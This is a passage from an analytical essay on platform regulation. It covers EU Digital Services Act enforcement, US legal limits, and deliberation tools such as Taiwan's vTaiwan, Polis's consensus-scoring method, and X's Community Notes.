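Companies write their own risk assessments, and outside auditors review their compliance and sometimes object. Child protection dominates the 2026 reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after it again refused to verify every visitor's age. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the reports do not establish whether companies are keeping people safe.

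**Access for researchers** is the part of the law closest to Matias's proposal. Rules that took effect in October 2025 set out how academics can apply for data that platforms do not publish. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a talk on the procedure by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work and study a systemic risk. They must also show that they cannot get the data elsewhere and can keep it secure, and they must apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides, and for most platforms that country is Ireland.

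By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any applications. Researchers can request public data through a simpler process, but the companies disagree about what counts as public, and many of those requests have failed too. A successful applicant would receive data but would have no right to alter a feed and see what happens. The closest substitute would be the records of the platforms' own experiments, which researchers asked for while the EU was drafting the rules.

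Enforcement of the Digital Services Act began with transparency. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, according to Bellissens's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026). IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations* lists the grounds as misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for complying on transparency and data access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). Researchers may therefore wait until January 2027, more than three years after the case began, for access that the law already required.

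The Commission is not very transparent itself. It never published its decision against X. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the public could read it only because the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released it.

Later cases have mostly concerned shopping, fraud and the protection of users. The Commission fined AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. AliExpress then had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to *DSA tracker #10*. Meta avoided a decision on its reporting tools by making binding commitments. Under these, users will be able to reach the tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). They will also be able to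 explain their case when they appeal against Meta's removal of a post or its decision to rank it lower.

Three days after the Commission accepted those commitments, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. If the finding stands, Meta reported the same danger year after year without dealing with it, which is good evidence that disclosure must be backed by enforcement.

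The case closest to the essay's diagnosis is against TikTok. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* describes a preliminary finding of February 2026 that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender system make the app addictive. TikTok calls this an "entirely meritless depiction". The Commission has since reached a similar preliminary view of Meta's services. Both cases are about users' wellbeing, and none of the decisions or findings described here concerns political hostility. In December 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had guarded against manipulation of its recommender system during Romania's presidential election, which is closer to what the essay says about a million bots. Political hostility is probably absent from the decisions and findings because a regulator can count clicks and scam advertisements, whereas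 the best experiments on polarization have found effects too small to make an easy legal case.

**American opposition** has grown along with enforcement. The dispute has moved beyond the travel ban and sanctions that Applebaum reported and into trade policy. In July 2026, 25 US lawmakers asked Trump to act against Europe's technology rules, according to *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026). *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that their request for an inquiry under Section 301, a trade law that can lead to tariffs, named the DSA. Days later, Trump announced a trade investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (CBS News, 2026) reports. *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* (Campbell, 2026) makes clear that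 the immediate cause was a fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law.

The DSA offers little support for the charge that Europe singles out American companies. Peers counts nearly half of the companies under the act's strictest rules as non-American, and AliExpress's fine was more than four times X's. But the threat of tariffs could make the Commission more cautious.

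### What American law allows

The First Amendment would prevent Congress from simply copying the DSA. In a summary Fukuyama quotes, Keller says that lawmakers cannot make platforms remove many kinds of dangerous speech, including political and medical misinformation, which rules out many proposals from the left. They also cannot make platforms carry particular messages, which rules out many proposals from the right.

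It is less clear whether ranking itself is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards. The Court did not decide whether this covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. Engagement-based ranking is close to this kind of feed, but a company could argue that valuing comments over likes is an editorial judgment.

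If courts accept that answer, the companies may lose some of their protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Later in 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims over videos it had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the "blackout challenge" they showed. The court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Other appeals courts have read Section 230's protection more broadly, but this ruling comes close to Collins's view that companies are their algorithms.

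Even transparency rules can conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, also from 2024, another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that required data on reach, without making companies characterize controversial speech, would probably have a better chance of surviving a challenge. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have given approved researchers access to platform data, in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither version became law.

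Lawsuits over injuries to individuals have achieved more. In August 2026 Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement that still needed a court's approval. The settlement supports Collins's advice to begin with existing law and harms to people, although it concerns harms to young users, not to democracy. Boutopoulou asks who outside the company will be able to check whether the new limits work.

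## Public-interest spaces and the Taiwanese model

Applebaum and Pomerantsev want to regulate existing platforms and also build digital public infrastructure, meaning online spaces that serve civic purposes instead of advertisers. Their essay discusses Ethan Zuckerman's comparison with public broadcasting, Vermont's Front Porch Forum and Ronaldo Lemos's proposal for online identity, but its most developed example is Taiwan.

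### Public broadcasting and neighbourhood forums

Zuckerman, who studies the internet at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, starts with radio. In the 1920s the Soviet Union used the new technology for state propaganda, the United States left it mostly to commercial stations, and Britain set up a public broadcaster. In *The Case for Digital Public Infrastructure*, a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Zuckerman argued that societies should decide which technologies they want, rather than just ask the platforms to behave better. He suggested paying for these technologies with a small tax on advertising that tracks users. Boing Boing (2021) likened his plan to a version of PBS, the American public television network, for internet infrastructure.

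The comparison with public broadcasting is most useful on funding, since a service can be worth having even if advertisers won't pay for it. It is weaker on audiences, because early listeners had few stations to choose from, whereas a public social network has to attract people who already use Facebook. Public money is also less secure than the analogy suggests. Congress cancelled federal funding for American public broadcasting in 2025, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, counts government attacks on public media among the threats to an informed democracy.

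His colleagues Rajendra-Nicolucci and Sugarman (2023), in *The Three-Legged Stool*, propose many small networks alongside the existing giants. They compare Facebook to a convention centre, which is a poor place to debate the speed limit on Main Street. Hosting a small network usually costs less than $500 a year, by their estimate, but moderation takes either dedicated volunteers or more money. They want users to help govern these networks, partly because this would teach people to run meetings and settle disagreements, as Tocqueville argued townships did.

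Front Porch Forum is the best-known working example. Members register with their real names and home addresses and read posts from their own area. A professional moderator reviews each post, and the posts go out once a day. The forum has no threaded conversations, so nobody can answer an insult within seconds. Most of its funding comes from local businesses' advertising, and it also asks members for donations.

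There is little evidence of Front Porch Forum's effects. In *Vermont's Front Porch Forum is brilliantly successful* (2018), the founder, Michael Wood-Lewis, recalls a conversation with local activists after a hurricane (apparently Tropical Storm Irene, in 2011). They told him that places that had used the forum for at least a year recovered faster because neighbours already knew whom to check on. This is plausible, but the places that joined early may already have had more active residents. Vermont is also one of the few states where many towns still govern themselves through town meetings, so the forum may work there because the local habits that Applebaum and Pomerantsev want to restore never quite disappeared.

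Collins thought that a public internet could not repair public debate alone, because local newspapers were dying, which helped misinformation spread. She proposed a "Superfund for the Internet", named after the American programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Large platforms would have to fund independent local journalism and fact-check. Her objection is a good one, since neighbours who want to discuss a school budget first need someone to report what is in it. The fact-checking duty would be harder to defend under the First Amendment than the payments.

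Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer who helped draft his country's internet bill of rights, addresses a different problem, how to tell people from bots. In a system of "self-sovereign identity", a university, an employer or a licensing office would issue a person with a digital credential. The person would keep it and use it to prove to a platform that a trusted body had vouched for them. The platform would know that a human was behind the account, but users could still write under pseudonyms. This would make a million fake accounts much harder to run, but it would not stop a real person from lying or renting out an account. It could also exclude people who have no such credentials.

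### What Audrey Tang told the authors

In December 2020, Applebaum and Pomerantsev interviewed Audrey Tang, a programmer and activist who was then Taiwan's digital minister. According to the transcript on archive.tw, they asked how Taiwan's civic platforms keep out people who take part in bad faith. Tang said that removing the reply button solved the problem automatically, because "the reply button allows the troll to grow". On Join, the government's petition platform, people can post arguments for or against a proposal and vote on them, but cannot reply to the other side. This design prevents quarrels, but it does not solve the whole problem automatically, because people can still post falsehoods or organize their friends to vote.

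Join also requires a mobile phone number, a rough version of the check Lemos has in mind, but lets people use pseudonyms. The interviewers objected that anonymous people behave worse. Tang replied that a pseudonym kept for years becomes an identity of its own, and that people with little power would not dare to raise some subjects under their legal names. Tang's "radical transparency" also protects citizens, since it requires the state to be open to the public and treats the reverse as surveillance. Tang published records of official meetings by default, but visitors could withhold their own words.

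In the interview, Tang described how Taiwan got Facebook to be more open about political advertising. Activists had photocopied campaign-finance records and crowdsourced their conversion into usable data. Journalists then found that most campaigns had not declared their spending on social media advertising. After the authorities began to publish campaign finances as open data, people asked why Facebook did not do the same for political advertisements. Tang had no legal power over the company but said it would face "social sanction", such as users publicly deleting their accounts, and Facebook complied. When the interviewers pointed out that Facebook had largely ignored a similar commitment in Europe, Tang replied that it had real competitors in Taiwan, including PTT, a discussion board that students run on open-source software.

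Polis is software that collects short statements and finds those supported across opposed groups. When Applebaum described it to her husband, a politician, he asked why anyone would still need politicians. Tang said that Polis was for "crowdsourced agenda-setting, nothing more, nothing less", and that negotiating and carrying out a policy remained traditional political work.

The interviewers doubted that any of this would transfer to the United States. Taiwanese charities had earned public trust during martial law and natural disasters, and after a typhoon people still tended to believe a charity's damage figures over the local government's. One interviewer said that American civil society was itself polarized, with each side believing different facts. Tang answered that admitting to a crisis was a good first step and recommended a papal encyclical on rebuilding trust, but this falls well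 short of a plan. The interviewers also asked whether the system depended on Tang or would survive a change of government. Tang said it would survive because all four main parties in parliament supported open government and officials had written the procedures into regulations.

### How Polis finds agreement

*The Atlantic* essay explains that Polis highlights consensus where other platforms favour outrage. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it does so:

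1. **Voting.** Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software records these votes in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement, as +1, −1 or 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times.
2. **Mapping.** A matrix with 100 statements has 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces it to the two dimensions that preserve the most variation. People who vote alike appear close together. As the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* points out, the axes do not stand for any particular statement.
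3. **Clustering.** A second standard method, K-means, divides the map into between two and five groups. The software chooses the number that gives the best separation, and changes it only after the same new number has come out best four times in a row.
4. **Scoring.** For each statement, the software estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together.

If A is the number of people in a group who agreed with the statement, and V is the number in that group who voted on it, then

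score = the product, over all groups, of (A + 1) / (V + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a neutral value of one half and keep the first few votes from counting too much. Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus", though "group-informed consensus" is now more common.

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and the software has divided them into a group of 80 and a group of 20.

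| | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Statement 2 | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

A simple majority count would rank statement 1 first. Polis ranks statement 2 well ahead because it multiplies the groups' scores together, so rejection by any one group sharply lowers a statement's score. The engagement score described earlier adds reactions together, so a post can rank first if one furious group comments on it enough.

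The method has two weaknesses. It favors vague statements, such as "regulation should be fair", because nearly everyone can agree with them. Its results also depend on how the software groups people. If the software treated the 100 people above as a single group, statement 1 would win.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, shows that this dependence matters in practice. He collected data from 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. His number differed from the one Polis had reported in 42 cases, and was usually higher. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. Gelauff does not claim that his groupings are better, but he could not reproduce the reported ones from the exported data.

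### From the Uber consultation to regulation

The essay's example of Polis is a consultation about Uber, held before Tang became a minister. In 2014 protesters in the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks over a trade deal with China. The government then asked civic technologists for a better way to consult the public, and volunteers from the g0v ("gov zero") community built vTaiwan. In July 2015 its organizers used Polis to ask whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxi companies.

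The organizers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider mix of people. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants in *Sorting a Public?*, who cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments in about a month. The software found four groups on the first day of voting, but only two by the third day, roughly for and against Uber.

Small and colleagues report that the two sides nevertheless agreed on much, including that drivers should carry liability insurance and that safety came first. Opponents of Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but many accepted that taxi services could improve. According to the essay, Uber agreed to train its drivers and pay transport taxes, and Taiwan Taxi, one of the country's largest fleets, promised better service. Moats and Tseng add that the transport ministry revised several clauses of the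 relevant rules.

The essay's phrase "a consensus was reached" makes the outcome of Taiwan's Uber debate sound more final than it was. Participants never agreed on the central legal question in 2015, which was whether Uber was a transport business or a technology company. Polis showed what both sides could accept, which helped officials write rules, but the main dispute was left to ordinary politics, as Tang said it should be. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan in February 2017, after the legislature sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport. It returned two months later by working with car-rental companies, until new rules in 2019 pushed it towards licensed taxi drivers.

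Moats and Tseng also doubt that there were two camps. The organizers had asked a question that invited a yes or no answer, and on the Polis map the participants look more like a single spectrum than two clusters. Moderators rewrote or deleted some comments, including several long ones arguing that Uber was already breaking the law and that the government should simply enforce it. In Moats and Tseng's own network diagrams, many comments drew support from both sides. They acknowledge that the diagrams leave out negative votes and so may hide some of the polarization, but this doesn't affect their objection to the question.

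### Who takes part, and who listens

Self-selection is the most obvious problem. Advertisements can bring a consultation to a wider range of people, but people still choose whether to answer, so 1,737 volunteers are not a representative sample of a country of 23 million.

Gelauff's figures also show that most participants do little. The median conversation had 332 participants. The median participant spent about four minutes voting in a first session, 8.5% came back for a second, and about one in six submitted a statement. Moderators rejected 45% of those statements, and Polis does not tell people what happened to theirs. Voting on 30 statements in four minutes may give a government useful information, but it gives participants little of the practice in running things together that Tocqueville admired.

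Polis's design also makes agreement more likely to appear. The formula it normally uses to choose which statement to show next gives a statement that its first ten voters all supported 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that its first ten voters all opposed. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomized trial in which people felt better represented by a summary produced with a method from voting theory than by the one from Polis.

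Governments can still ignore the results. Supporters of vTaiwan often cite a figure from 2018, when about 80% of its 26 consultations had led to some government action, but this figure does not show what the government would have done anyway. The project has since shrunk. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, it now has no direct government support, five to seven active volunteers and about 50 participants at a typical event, mostly educated people aged 20 to 40. The volunteers have no figures on how many policies they have influenced, though they say Taiwan's human rights commission used some of their suggestions on a draft AI law.

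They have also tried using language models to summarize discussions and tone down participants' wording. In one case the model confused people by replacing a Mandarin word for "driver", which is also slang for someone who collects cash for fraudsters, with a phrase about the "basic labor" of fraud gangs. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) had already warned that the limits of language models affect the quality of such summaries. Researchers still use vTaiwan to test new methods, as in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), which combines online voting with face-to-face discussion.

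Applebaum and Pomerantsev were therefore right to worry about durability, at least for vTaiwan. The official side has lasted better. Tang told interviewers in a conversation on archive.tw (2020) that by January 2020 a network of "participation officers" in the ministries had handled 60 cases with a process modelled on vTaiwan's. Regulations require every ministry to have such officers, and according to a later summary on archive.tw, this rule has kept Join going.

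Taiwan has also partly addressed self-selection. In March 2024, Tang's ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used celebrities' faces. It chose about 450 volunteers who together roughly matched the population, and they discussed the problem online in groups of about ten. They supported making platforms verify their advertisers and share liability for victims' losses, and a law passed that July included both ideas.

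This is a stronger example than Uber, because the participants talked to one another and the law followed within months. But vTaiwan's volunteers thought lawmakers had neglected the risk that the new anti-fraud powers posed to human rights, so they held their own event on the law that December. A representative group can support a measure without foreseeing everything a legislature will add to it.

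### Ranking for agreement elsewhere

The United States has begun to hold such consultations too, despite the authors' doubts. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to ask residents what they wanted over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements, and more than half of the statements won at least 80% agreement. The turnout was impressive for a small city, and Americans of both parties evidently agree about a lot, but most of the questions were local. Residents who agree that the area needs more medical specialists may still disagree about who won the 2020 election, the kind of division that worried the interviewers.

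Anthropic, an AI company, used Polis in 2023 to ask about 1,000 American adults which principles a language model should follow. It trained an experimental model on the statements that drew support across groups. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable. Anthropic later adopted one of the public's principles, on disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. As in Taiwan, participants could set an agenda, but the organization that consulted them decided which ideas to use.

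Ranking for agreement has reached the most people through Community Notes, the system on X that attaches users' corrections to misleading posts. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in 2021. Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square*, class it with Polis as "bridging-based ranking", meaning ranking that favours what people on different sides support. All three work for the organization behind Polis, and their paper presents Birdwatch as building on Polis's methods. The mathematics differs, however. Community Notes does not sort people into groups. It models each rating roughly as

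rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for the support a note gets because it suits one side. X displays the note only if the helpfulness term is still high enough without that support, which usually requires approval from people who normally disagree.

Community Notes shows, as no Polis consultation could, that a large commercial platform can run such a system. Notes reduce the sharing of a misleading post once they appear. But X never displays most of the notes that users propose, and the rest often appear after a post has spread widely. The system also does not affect how the main feed ranks posts, so a false post can keep rising while raters try to agree on a correction.
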